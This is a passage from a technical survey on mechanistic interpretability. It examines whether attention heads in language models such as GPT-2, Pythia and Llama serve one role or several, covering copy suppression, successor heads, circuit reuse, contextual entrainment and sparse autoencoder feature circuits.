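With an equals sign in place of C, the head also appeared to do induction from a comma. Heimersheim and Janiak suspected that this helps with default values such as `size=None`. They concluded that the head's behaviour depends on the wider context and not only on the current token, but they did not work out how it switches. Their account of the task was also incomplete, since a circuit of eight heads got only 42% of the prompts right.

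Researchers later examined the same head on 5,000 prompts from the model's training data. They collected about five million rows of its attention pattern, each showing the head's attention from one position. They labelled a row if one simple behaviour accounted for at least 95% of it. Attention to preceding tokens was the most common behaviour, followed by inactivity, and many rows had no label. For two kinds of indented line break, about 87% of rows were unlabelled. Most of these seemed to show a third behaviour, in which the head attends from one line break to an earlier one with deeper indentation.

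The researchers then wrote templates that required each behaviour. At the position where they expected the head to matter, they made it attend only to the start of the text.

| What head 1.4 does | Prompts | Right token ranked first, head intact | Right token ranked first, attention redirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% | 25% |
| Attends to a more deeply indented line | 50 | 100% | 4% |
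| Attends to preceding tokens | 50 | 100% | 80% |

In the last row, the model usually still ranked the right token first, but that token's average probability fell from 0.87 to 0.40. Redirecting the head's attention at other positions had little effect. The model therefore relies on head 1.4 for all three behaviours, at least on these templates. One head may serve all three because this saves parameters, which would matter most in a model this small.

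### A successor head that also completes acronyms

Larger models have heads like this too. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, described heads that raise the logit of the next item in a sequence, such as "Tuesday" when they attend to "Monday". They identified these heads from the weights alone. For a token with embedding $e$, they computed

$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \text{MLP}_0(e)$$

where $\text{MLP}_0$ is the first MLP block and $W_U$ is the matrix that produces the logits. They did this for a list of numbers, days, months, letters and similar tokens. A head qualified if, for more than half of them, the successor got a higher logit than any other item in its sequence. Models with as few as 31 million and as many as 12 billion parameters had successor heads.

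Like the copy score for name movers, the result holds in any kind of text but only for the tokens tested, so the head may also do other things.

Gould and colleagues looked for other roles for head 12.0 of Pythia-1.4B, the model's best successor head, by testing it on 128 passages from the Pile, a large collection of training text. At each position, they replaced the head's direct contribution to the logits with its average and recorded how much worse the model's prediction became. They then categorized the cases where the head had helped by which tokens it attended to and which token came next.

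Succession accounted for 38.2% of the total benefit. Acronyms, copying an earlier token, and "greater-than" cases together accounted for about a third. In an acronym case, the head helped to predict "MR" after "Medical Research Council Technology (". In a greater-than case, the head might attend to "first" when the text continues with "third". The remaining 28.7% fitted none of the categories.

The greater-than cases may be imprecise succession rather than a separate function, because Gould and colleagues found that the head's weights generally favour later items in a sequence over earlier ones. Copying hardly ever occurred where 12.0 was the most important head for the prediction. Acronyms are much harder to explain as a by-product of succession, and Gould and colleagues considered the combination the cleanest example of polysemanticity then known in a large language model. However, the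 categories rest on simple rules about tokens, so they show that the head helped where an acronym came next, but not how it found the letters.

### How many heads are polysemantic?

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, inspected all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. For each layer they trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The activation here was the output of the layer's 12 heads placed side by side, so each feature's direction $d_i$ consists of 12 slices, one for each head. The length of a slice shows roughly how much that head contributes to the feature:

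$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

The researchers looked at the ten features with the highest $h_{i,k}$ for each head $k$, using examples of text that activated them. In 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. The other 130, or about 90%, seemed to have at least two roles. Kissane and colleagues noted that ten related features don't prove that a head is monosemantic. They might also have missed some monosemantic heads, either because the common pattern was too abstract to notice or because the SAE had learned misleading features.

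One objection is that this reasoning is circular, because it assumes that SAE features are the right units for dividing up a head's work and then finds that the work has many units. SAEs often split one general function into narrow features. Kissane and colleagues themselves found hundreds of induction features, each tied to a particular next token, and a head that did only induction could write all of them. Someone who knows about induction will group those features together, but the features of a general function that nobody has named yet could easily look like unrelated topics.

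Features without a clear meaning would push the count the same way. In random samples from each layer, about 80% of the features were interpretable on average. If a single unclear feature were enough to disqualify a head, and features were unclear independently of one another, only $0.8^{10} \approx 11\%$ of heads would pass even if every head had just one job. That is close to the 14 out of 144 (10%) that did pass. Both assumptions are probably too harsh, since a head's top features may be clearer than average and an inspector can overlook an odd one. Still, the calculation shows that the 90% figure is an unreliable estimate of how many heads have more than one job.

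The limit of ten features causes errors in the opposite direction, because an eleventh might reveal another role. A feature with a large slice also isn't necessarily active often, so the top ten may not show what the head does most often.

The top SAE features of head 10.2 suggested that it does two very different jobs: copying digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and predicting the random-looking characters at the end of a web link. Kissane and colleagues checked this without using an SAE. They wrote artificial prompts for each task and ablated the heads of layer 10 one at a time. For both tasks, ablating 10.2 increased the model's loss the most.

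This answers the objection for head 10.2, since the head's importance to both tasks doesn't depend on an SAE. The objection still applies to the count, because the check covered only one of 144 heads. The check also compared that head only with others in its layer, and it measured the head's importance without showing what the head does in each task.

Two induction heads, 5.1 and 5.5, provided a better test of whether SAE features reflect something real. Their features suggested that 5.1 needs at least two matching tokens to do induction, while 5.5 needs only one. The researchers took natural examples with two matching tokens and changed one of those tokens. Head 5.1's average attention to the token predicted by induction fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5's was still 0.43. SAE features can therefore lead to correct predictions about heads, even if the number of features is a poor measure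 of how many jobs a head does.

Circuit comparisons suggest that heads are more specialised than whole MLP blocks. When Li and Subramani compared the circuits of different tasks, the modules that two tasks shared were mostly MLP blocks, while most heads belonged to only one of the two circuits. The heads could still be polysemantic, because they may have other functions in tasks that Li and Subramani didn't test.

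### Functions spread over several heads

A head's importance for a task can also change while the prompts stay the same. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) multiplied the output of every head in four Llama 3 models by a number between 0 and 1, called a gate, and adjusted the gates so that the model predicted the right answers as well as possible. They then continued adjusting the gates in two ways, once with a slight pressure to keep heads on and once with a slight pressure to switch them off. A head is facilitating if it stays on despite the pressure to switch it off, interfering if it goes off despite the pressure to keep it on, and irrelevant if it follows the pressure in both cases.

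They repeated the procedure ten times with different random seeds for each model and each of three sets of tasks. Of all heads, 84.0% were facilitating or interfering in at least one run, but few had either role in every run. The table gives the range across the four models.

| Tasks | Heads facilitating in every run | Heads facilitating in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 67.9–72.8% |
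| Common sense | 3.0–18.7% | 56.6–75.4% |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3% | 74.4–81.1% |

The ten runs show that many different sets of heads are enough for a task, and that the importance of one head depends on which others are switched on. The backup name movers were an early example of this. Because all ten runs used the same tasks, they can't show that a head does different jobs on different text, so the 84.0% is not a measure of polysemanticity.

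In a second experiment, Nam and colleagues varied the prompts, posing simple tasks, such as turning a singular noun into a plural, through either ten examples or an instruction. They fitted gates on five tasks to keep one format working and disable the other, then tested the gates on a sixth. When the sixth task was plurals, gates meant to disable instructions cut accuracy on instructions from 98% to 0% and accuracy on examples only to 92%. Gates meant to disable examples cut accuracy on examples from 98% to 0%, but also cut accuracy on instructions to 21%. The two formats thus depend on partly different heads, and how cleanly the formats can be separated varies by task.

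In ordinary language models, nobody knows the correct division of labour in advance, so it's hard to tell a polysemantic head from one that shares a single task with other heads. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) avoids this problem by studying transformers trained on artificial sequences. Several independent hidden factors generate each sequence, and theory specifies how an ideal predictor should update its estimate of each one. The trained models represented the factors in perpendicular parts of the residual stream, but the division of work among heads varied. Some heads specialised in one factor, some combined with others to handle a single factor, and some worked on several.

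This happens because the task constrains only the sum of the heads' outputs. There are many ways to split the computation among heads that give the same sum, and the split that emerges depends on the number of heads, the process that generates the data and the course of training. A head can therefore look meaningless on its own even though the group carries out a precise computation. Because the factors had perpendicular representations, the result also supports the idea that heads can be polysemantic without superposition, though only on artificial data.

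In May 2026, Luger and colleagues suspected that some functions in real language models are spread over heads in this way, but they knew of no confirmed example. In October, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) added some indirect evidence. Its method divides a model's weight matrices into small components that can span several heads. Most of the components that determine where a layer attends had some weight in every head, and none was confined to a single head. The paper calls this evidence weak, because a component can have weight in a head without doing anything useful there.

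### Looking at a head across ordinary text

The clearest recent example of a polysemantic head comes from Luger and colleagues, who used HeadVis to study heads of Claude Haiku 3.5 across a large sample of text. One early head was already known to measure line width. At a line break, it attends to the previous line break and, together with character-counting heads in the layer before, computes the length of the line. On broader text, it also attends from the second token to the first in years such as 1776, which the model splits into "1" and "776", and between the parts of long words, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". These three behaviours covered most of the examples that Luger and colleagues saw.

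Different tokens can produce similar activations, so what looks like three behaviours to a person might be one computation in the head. To check, Luger and colleagues collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs where its output was largest and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary the most. The behaviours formed separate clusters in the queries, the keys and the outputs. This analysis does not use an SAE, so the circularity objection does not apply, but it covers only one head, which the researchers chose because its behaviours separated so cleanly. They regard the clusters more as a clue than as a test. They have not run a direct test, which would replace the head with three narrower ones and check that the three together reproduce its output.

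Even a correct list of a head's behaviours can be imprecise. Varying the year in a fixed prompt showed that one head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that nothing in the examples had suggested.

Browsing heads one by one is slow, and an automatic score would help. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, measure how far a head departs from its own average behaviour. Let $W_{st}$ be the average attention that a head pays from token $s$ to token $t$ when $t$ is present, and $\mu_t$ the average vector that it copies from $t$. If each token occurs once in a text $X$, the predicted output at $s$ is

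$$\hat z_{sX} = \sum_{t \in X} \frac{W_{st}}{\sum_{t' \in X} W_{st'}}\, \mu_t$$

and the deviation is $1 - \cos(z_{sX}, \hat z_{sX})$, where $z_{sX}$ is the actual output. The deviation can be large because the head attends to different tokens than usual, or because the tokens it attends to carry information specific to this text.

Averaged over all heads of GPT-2, the deviation was 0.29 on both ordinary text and random tokens. It rose to 0.46 when part of a random sequence repeated, which allowed induction to predict the next token. In the newer Gemma-2-2B, the deviation was 0.47 on ordinary text, 0.41 on random tokens and 0.54 on random sequences with a repeated part.

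But a high deviation doesn't mean that a head is polysemantic. The GPT-2 head whose deviation rose most on repeated text was 5.1, a known induction head, and induction is a single job whose output inherently depends on context. The deviation could also miss polysemantic heads. Attention from "776" to "1" and from "ability" to "interpret" depends largely on the pair of tokens, so the averages would predict much of it. Adler and colleagues present the deviation as a measure of context-specific computation, not as a count of roles.

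Two other heads from HeadVis were harder to judge. One seemed to pick out the item that does not belong. It was tested on 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city. On ordinary text, some examples did not involve places and others had no odd one out, so the rule covers only part of what the head does.

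The other head was known for selecting the answer to multiple-choice questions. None of its strongest examples in ordinary text were multiple-choice questions, and its activations formed a continuous cloud with no clusters. Different features were active when the model answered a question, classified the sentiment of a sentence or continued a dialogue. In each case, though, the head copied content that the model had marked as relevant to what it was about to write. Luger and colleagues guess that this is a single, general role, but they are not fully convinced because they examined only a handful of examples and have not described the role precisely enough to test it on the rest.

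## Several unrelated roles or one general role

A head that gets a different label on each task might have several unrelated roles, or it might have one general role that each label describes too narrowly, as Luger and colleagues suspect of their multiple-choice head.

The two readings lead to different predictions. If the head has one role, knowing that role should let a researcher predict what the head does on new text, and blocking the mechanism behind it should stop every behaviour that depends on it. If the head has several roles, a researcher should be able to block one and leave the others intact. In both cases, the description of a role has to be specific enough to be wrong. "Adds a vector to the residual stream" doesn't count as a role because it is true of every head on every prompt.

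### Copy suppression

Wang and colleagues called head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small (also written L10H7) a negative name mover because it lowers the logit of the correct name on IOI prompts. Other researchers had found anti-induction heads, which also lower the logit of the correct token, in this case the one that induction heads promote on repeated text.

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues proposed a single role that covers both cases. Take the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war":

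1. Earlier modules raise the logit of a token that is already in the text, here "love".
2. Head 10.7, active at "and", attends back to "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

Head 10.7 suppresses a prediction that comes from the name movers on IOI prompts and would come from induction heads on repeated text. The suppression looks like a mistake in both tasks because copying happens to be correct there, but copying is often wrong in ordinary text. For example, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", the model leans towards a third "Adobe", but the next word is "passwords".

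Two results connect the labels. When McDougall and colleagues replaced the name movers' input to head 10.7 with values from sentences with unrelated names, the head no longer attended much more to the right name than to the other (the difference was only 0.08). They also scored heads from several models for suppression on IOI and for anti-induction on random repeated tokens. Among heads that did both, the two scores were strongly correlated, and 10.7 ranked first on each.

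A test of what head 10.7 does elsewhere used OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. It sampled from the 5% of positions where the head had the largest effect. A case counted as showing the three steps if a token already in the text met three conditions: it was among the model's ten most likely predictions before the head acted, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. Of the sampled cases, 80% met all three conditions.

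### Evidence from the weights

The head's weights support the second and third steps for most of the vocabulary. For the third step, McDougall and colleagues computed $W_U\, W_{OV}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E)$, the product that Gould and colleagues used to find successor heads, but with the embeddings of all tokens ($W_E$) instead of just one. Each column shows how every logit changes when the head attends to one token. If the head suppresses what it attends to, the entry for that token should be among the most negative in its column. For 84.70% of tokens, that entry was among the ten most negative of about 50,000. Many of the exceptions were function words, such as "of" and "the". On real text, when the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases.

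For the second step, the researchers replaced the OV matrix with the QK matrix. As queries, they used the directions that raise each token's logit, which are the directions a prediction leaves in the residual stream. For 95.72% of tokens, the query matched the same token's key better than any other key. The researchers also tested whether the head might simply look for earlier copies of the current token, since GPT-2 Small uses one matrix for both embeddings and logits. The match was much weaker when they built the queries from current tokens instead of predictions.

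These calculations use idealised inputs, whereas real queries and keys contain much else. McDougall and colleagues therefore ran an ablation that keeps only copy suppression. At each position, they kept the head's contributions from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted there, and replaced the rest with averages. From each remaining contribution, they kept only the part that lowers the attended token's own logit. They then measured how far the output probabilities moved from those of the intact model, using KL divergence, and compared this with ablating the head's whole direct effect on the logits:

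$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{copy suppression kept}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{head ablated}}} = 0.769$$

Copy suppression therefore preserves 76.9% of the head's effect by this measure. In the 1% of cases where the head mattered most, the figure was 88.1%. Restricting only the head's attention preserved 95.2% of the effect, while restricting only its output preserved 81.1%.

### The other 23.1%

Some of the remainder may be a looser form of copy suppression, in which the head most strongly suppresses a variant of the token it attends to. After attending to "prisons", for example, it suppresses "prison" the most. In 42% of the cases that McDougall and colleagues examined, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but not the first. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a related form, such as a plural or a different capitalisation. The ablation keeps only the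 attended token's own direction, so it removes much of this effect.

A stricter ablation, which recomputed the head's attention from predictions alone, preserved only 25% of the effect. The figure rose to 61% when the researchers included related words and fitted a correction for each token. They concluded that the head "has other important functions". But they suspected that the worst failures were copy suppression that their method had missed, because in 39 of the 57 worst cases the head attended most to a capitalised word. They could not identify all the directions that influence the head's attention.

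The percentage also depends on the measure. Copy suppression accounts for 82% of the head's net effect on the model's loss, but only 45% if one sums the absolute changes in loss at every position, so that increases and decreases don't cancel. The same restrictions preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, although head 10.7 had the highest score. A head with a different role can therefore score well above zero, so 76.9% is less impressive than it first appears.

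The result makes it unlikely that 10.7 has several equally important roles. The head could still have a minor additional role, since one responsible for a twentieth of its effect would easily fit into the remainder. McDougall and colleagues also don't explain when the head suppresses strongly and when only slightly.

Why such heads form is also uncertain. One explanation McDougall and colleagues consider is that they correct naive copying by earlier heads, which would mean that copying develops first in training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) found this order in models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. But the heads in those models help on IOI-style prompts by lowering the score of the repeated name, whereas head 10.7 lowers the score of the correct name, so the two kinds of head may work differently.

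### Heads that several tasks share

Head 10.0 of GPT-2 Small is a name mover on IOI, but it also moves the names of countries. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) studies prompts that ask for the capital of a country. At the last token, heads 9.8 and 10.0 attend to the country and raise its logit, and a later MLP block turns the country into its capital. Lv and colleagues call this passing an argument to a function. Both of head 10.0's roles can be described as copying what it attends to, and the head was also active on a variety of other tasks. Head 9.8 looks more specialised, because it was active mainly on prompts about countries and its OV matrix maps some countries directly to their capitals.

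*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two whole circuits in GPT-2 Medium, which was used because GPT-2 Small did poorly on the second task, Colored Objects. After one worked example, the prompt describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, followed by a question about the pencil's colour. GPT-2 Medium's answer was always one of the three colours, but it was correct only 49.6% of the time.

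The IOI and Colored Objects circuits both begin with duplicate-token and induction heads and end with mover heads. They differ in the middle, where Colored Objects relies on three "content gatherer" heads instead of IOI's inhibition heads. The content gatherer heads pass on which object the question is about, which steers the mover heads towards that object's colour. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 (78%) are in both.

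A polysemantic head could also appear in two circuits, so the overlap doesn't prove that the shared heads have one role. Better evidence for a single role is that, on both tasks, the more the main mover heads attended to a word, the more they promoted it.

Merullo and colleagues also tested whether the steering from IOI would work on colours. The three inhibition heads were active on Colored Objects, but they spread their attention over all the colours and slightly hurt performance. The researchers forced these heads, and one negative mover, to attend only to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7% with no new errors, and it reached 81.5% when they forced only the inhibition heads. The rise is not surprising, since the intervention supplied the information about which colours were wrong. The movers' response is more informative. They attended less to the wrong colours, as the IOI circuit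 predicts, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.

Overlap depends on the tasks and the model. Merullo and colleagues chose Colored Objects because its solution seemed similar to IOI's. A circuit for the greater-than task shared only 3 of its 18 components with the IOI circuit. Of the 16 components in the capitals circuit, 4 were in both the IOI and Colored Objects circuits, and all 4 were movers. In larger models, the ten most important heads for IOI and the ten for Colored Objects had five in common (GPT-2 Large) or none (GPT-2 XL). Even in GPT-2 XL, four of the ten IOI heads acted as movers on both tasks, so two tasks can rely on different heads of the same kind.

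Two tasks may also share heads because their answers have the same format. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found partial reuse of heads between two tasks with yes/no answers, but could not determine whether the shared heads processed the evidence or only the answer. IOI and Colored Objects raise a similar problem, because both tasks end by copying one of several listed words. The 2026 paper advises against assuming that heads will or won't be reused in a new setting.

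### A shared core beneath relation-specific heads

Language models give higher logits to tokens that have already appeared in the prompt, even irrelevant ones. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, named this contextual entrainment. They searched Llama-3.1-8B for heads that could be switched off to reduce it, running a separate search for each type of fact. The search selected 36 of the model's 1,024 heads for capitals and 110 for products and their companies. Switching off the 36 heads for capitals moved the distracting word from an average rank of about 38 to about 1,290. Because the sets differed, Niu and colleagues concluded that the heads were specific to a type of fact, although they noticed some overlap.

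Different sets needn't mean different mechanisms, since many sets of heads can be enough even for one task. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, repeated the search for 19 relations in the same model, with prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". They also ran one search on a mixture of all the relations. Let $M$ be the logit of the right answer minus that of the distracting one. The recovery from switching off a set of heads $S$ is

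$$R_S = \frac{M_S(x_{\text{distracted}}) - M(x_{\text{distracted}})}{M(x_{\text{clean}}) - M(x_{\text{distracted}})}$$

so a value of 1 means that the ablation restores everything the distraction took away.

| 80 heads switched off | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| Found on the mixture | 1.464 |
| Found on the relation itself | 1.404 |
| Found on the relation's family | 1.306 |
| Family search, without the mixture's heads | 0.959 |
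| Heads that the separate searches rarely selected | 0.082 |

Zheng and Shi also report that 75 of the mixture's 80 heads appeared in at least one of the 19 separate searches, though 19 random sets of 80 heads would be expected to include about 63 of them. The average overlap is stronger evidence, because a relation's set shared 32.8 heads on average with the mixture's set, compared with 6.25 expected by chance.

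The effect of the heads still depends on the relation. Heads found on one relation improved $M$ by 4.72 on that relation, by 3.16 on other relations in its family and by 2.80 on unrelated ones. Zheng and Shi therefore describe each set of heads as a shared core plus heads specific to the family and the relation. They found a similar pattern in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

Searching separately for each relation also seems to pick up heads that retrieve facts. Without a distracting sentence, the intact model had the right answer among its top three predictions 82.9% of the time. This rose to 84.1% with the mixture's heads switched off, but fell to an average of 78.5% with the relation-specific sets switched off. The core does, however, help with tasks that depend on information in the prompt, where switching it off lowered top-ten accuracy from 66.9% to 61.0%. This would make sense if the core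 promotes words from the prompt in general, relevant or not.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found a smaller shared part. In six models, they switched off the 2% to 4% of heads that at least half of their relation-specific searches had selected. The boost that a sentence gets from already being in the prompt fell from 2.02 to 1.11 in average log-probability per token. Switching off the full relation-specific sets cut it to 0.05, but reduced accuracy more on prompts without a distraction. Liu and Chu's searches determined the number of heads in each set, while Zheng and Shi always used 80, which may account for some of the difference.

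### Mixing as computation

A neuron might also respond to two concepts because it computes something from both. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) suggests that a neuron responding to "late" and "party" may represent a relationship between them, such as "fashionable". If so, the neuron has one role, and a researcher who looks at each concept separately will miss it.

An obvious test is to compare the neuron's response $r$ to both concepts with its responses to each alone:

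$$I = r(\text{both}) - r(\text{late}) - r(\text{party}) + r(\text{neither})$$

If the neuron merely adds the two, $I$ is zero. But a non-zero value doesn't prove the proposal. Suppose a neuron computes $\max(0, a + b - 0.5)$, where $a$ and $b$ are each 1 when their concept is present and 0 otherwise. It outputs 0 when neither concept is present, 0.5 when only one is, and 1.5 when both are, so $I = 0.5$, even if $a$ and $b$ are unrelated features that happen to share the neuron. One would also need to show that later modules use the combination.

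Claflin's experiments used the features of an SAE rather than individual neurons. The SAE had 50,000 features and was trained on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B. A second network predicted the SAE's error term from weighted sums of its features and products of pairs of features. This reduced the error by about 23%, but the weighted sums supplied 95.5% of the correction, and Claflin accepts that a much larger SAE might learn some of those sums. Only the products, which supplied the other 4.5%, are directly relevant to the idea that the model computes relations between concepts.

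Claflin then trained another SAE inside the second network and selected one of its 7,500 features, which responded differently to combinations of formal or casual and emotional or neutral text. Fixing this feature at chosen values changed the logits of formal and emotional words in a way that formality and emotion did not explain separately (p = 0.027). This is modest evidence from a single selected feature, and the feature's meaning is unclear because the text that most activated such features was mainly words like "that" and punctuation marks.

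### Criteria for one role or several

If a component has one general role, a single description should predict its behaviour on unseen text. Copy suppression meets this criterion best, because it predicts where head 10.7 will attend and which logit will fall, and it holds on ordinary web text as well as on IOI. The mover heads meet the criterion over a narrower range of tasks. The entrainment heads meet it only as a group, because sets of heads found on one relation work on others, but the experiments don't establish what each head does. Claflin's proposal doesn't yet meet it, because it has no tested description of any neuron.

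Predicting a head's function from its weights takes little compute, but the predictions need checking in context. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) used weights to score how strongly heads suppress particular kinds of token. For names, in one model, the scores had a correlation with the heads' outputs of 0.99 without surrounding context and 0.72 with it.

Interventions can reveal whether two behaviours are separable. Merullo and colleagues provide the best evidence for a common mechanism, because steering that works on names had the predicted effect on colours. Replacing the name movers' input removed head 10.7's preference for the right name, as copy suppression predicts. A fuller test would block copy suppression and check whether the head's effects on IOI and on repeated text both disappear. In the entrainment studies, researchers could separate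 the shared heads from the relation-specific ones, but that doesn't show whether one head's roles are separable. Claflin's intervention on one feature can't show whether a neuron's responses to two concepts are separable.

The last criterion is the share of the unit's effect that the description explains, measured on broad text and compared with the score of units that have other roles. Only head 10.7 has been measured this way. The recovery scores for entrainment measure how much of the distraction disappears, so every head could have other roles even if the score were 1. The 78% overlap is a percentage of heads, and Claflin's percentages measure the error of an SAE. The share needed depends on the purpose. For naming 10.7, 76.9% is probably sufficient, but anyone who plans to switch the head off also needs to know what else it does.

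## The argument for features as nodes, and how a feature circuit is built

A circuit whose nodes are heads records only each head's total effect, even if the head has several roles. In 2024, two groups tried smaller nodes that they hoped would each have a single role. Marks and colleagues built circuits out of SAE features in the open models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Ge, Zhu and colleagues did the same for GPT-2 Small in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*.

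Neither paper lays out its argument premise by premise, but together they support this version:

1. Many heads, MLP blocks and neurons mix unrelated functions.
2. An effect measured in one context reveals only the functions that are active in that context.
3. On any given token, a module's output is close to a sum of a few directions, each of which has one meaning.
4. These directions keep their meaning in other contexts.

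If all four premises hold, the directions are better nodes than the modules, because a direction's role found on one set of prompts will carry over to others.

Premise 1 is well supported for at least some heads, such as head 10.2 of GPT-2 Small, which matters both for copying digits and for completing web links. Premise 2 follows from the definition of an effect, because an effect depends on the prompts, the contrast and the metric. Ge and colleagues combine the two premises to argue that, because heads and neurons are polysemantic, an explanation of one is not guaranteed to hold outside the distribution used to study it. Marks and colleagues add that circuits made of such units are hard to use in practice.

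The other two premises are less secure. An SAE's training rewards short sums regardless of what the directions mean, so people have to check their meaning afterwards. Premise 4 matters most to the argument, because a feature whose role changed with context would have the same defect as a head. Neither paper tests this premise systematically, and Li and Subramani have since found preliminary evidence that feature circuits fail to be both stable across a task's examples and specific to the task.

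### A head that seems to do nothing

Suppose a head can write two features into the residual stream. Feature A is active in French text and adds 1 to the logit of "et" ("and") per unit of activation. Feature B is active in lists and adds 1 to the logit of a comma per unit of activation. Neither affects any other logit. In French prose, A has an activation of 2 and B is off. In English lists, B has an activation of 3 and A is off. Just before the last item in a French list, both have an activation of 2.

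The effects below are the amounts by which the metric falls when a researcher removes the head or the feature.

| Prompts | Metric (difference between two logits) | Head | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French prose | "et" minus "and" | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| English lists | comma minus "and" | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| French lists, before the last item | "et" minus comma | 0 | +2 | −2 |

Someone who studies this head only on French prose will call it a French head, and someone who studies it only on English lists will call it a comma head. Both labels are correct for the prompts studied. On French lists, ablating the head changes nothing, so it drops out of the circuit even though it contributes to both options the model is choosing between. With features as nodes, the circuit for French lists contains both A and B, with opposite signs, and A has the same label as it does in French prose.

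A careful researcher could get this result from the whole head by patching in its output from an English list in which B is equally active. This would remove A, keep B and lower the metric by 2. But they would first have to suspect that the head deals with both language and lists. The example also assumes premises 3 and 4, because it stipulates that the head's output splits in this way and that A means the same thing in prose and in lists.

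A feature's effects can still cancel across prompts. Feature B helps on English lists and hurts on French ones, so its average effect over equal numbers of the three kinds of prompt is only 1/3.

### Why supervised probes were not enough

Researchers already had ways of finding meaningful directions. One is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a labelled property, such as whether a sentence is true, from a model's activations. The weights of a linear probe give a direction for that property. Other methods start from a hypothesis about the steps a model takes and search for the part of the activation space that holds the result of each step.

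All of these methods require researchers to know in advance what to look for, or to "begin with the answer", as Marks and colleagues put it in an earlier version of their paper. Mueller and colleagues give an example where the obvious guess was wrong. Researchers expected a model that plays the board game Othello to represent which pieces are black and which are white. Later work showed that the model represents which pieces belong to the player whose turn it is and which belong to the opponent, so its representation of the same piece switches with every move.

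A probe can also detect a property that the model never uses, because the activations may still correlate with it. The direction the probe finds then has no effect on the output.

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a large but finite set of directions without any labels, which people or language models then label. This can reveal features nobody expected, but labelling is slow, and Mueller and colleagues warn that verbal descriptions of features often both cover too much and miss too much. The SAE may also need retraining if the model is fine-tuned. Like probes, SAEs are correlational because they learn from activations alone, so ablation or patching is still needed to show which features the model uses.

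### How an SAE splits an activation

Let $x$ be an activation vector, such as the output of an MLP block at one token. The encoder turns $x$ into a much longer list of feature activations, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximation of $x$:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_E(x - b_D) + b_E\big), \qquad \hat x = W_D f + b_D = \sum_i f_i v_i + b_D$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature's activation is either zero or positive. The vector $v_i$, column $i$ of $W_D$, is the direction of feature $i$. The vectors $b_E$ and $b_D$ are constants learned in training. The error term, $\varepsilon = x - \hat x$, is the part of $x$ that the sum doesn't capture.

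Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

over a very large number of activations. The first part penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many or large feature activations. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Marks and colleagues fix the length of every $v_i$ at 1, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by making the activations smaller and the directions longer.

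The three directions in a plane that illustrated superposition earlier also show why the penalty matters. Call them $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$. They are 120 degrees apart and add up to zero. If only the first feature is present, so that $x = v_1$, then

$$x = (1 + t)\,v_1 + t\,v_2 + t\,v_3$$

for every $t \ge 0$. All these descriptions of $x$ are exact, but their activations add up to $1 + 3t$. The penalty is therefore smallest at $t = 0$, where the description uses one feature instead of three.

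The penalty also biases $f_1$ downward. With $\lambda = 0.2$, setting $f_1$ to 1 gives a loss of 0.2, while setting it to 0.9 gives $0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19$. Training therefore pushes $f_1$ toward 0.9, and the missing tenth of the feature ends up in the error term.

An encoder can achieve this by taking the dot product of $x$ with each direction and subtracting 0.1. It works less well when the first two features occur together. Then $x = v_1 + v_2$, both features get an activation of 0.4, and 60% of the vector is left in the error term. An error term can thus contain features already in the dictionary, as well as ones the SAE never learned.

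### 512 neurons and 4,096 features

SAEs became a standard tool for studying language models after *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied them to a one-layer transformer. Many of the 512 neurons in its MLP block were polysemantic. One responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

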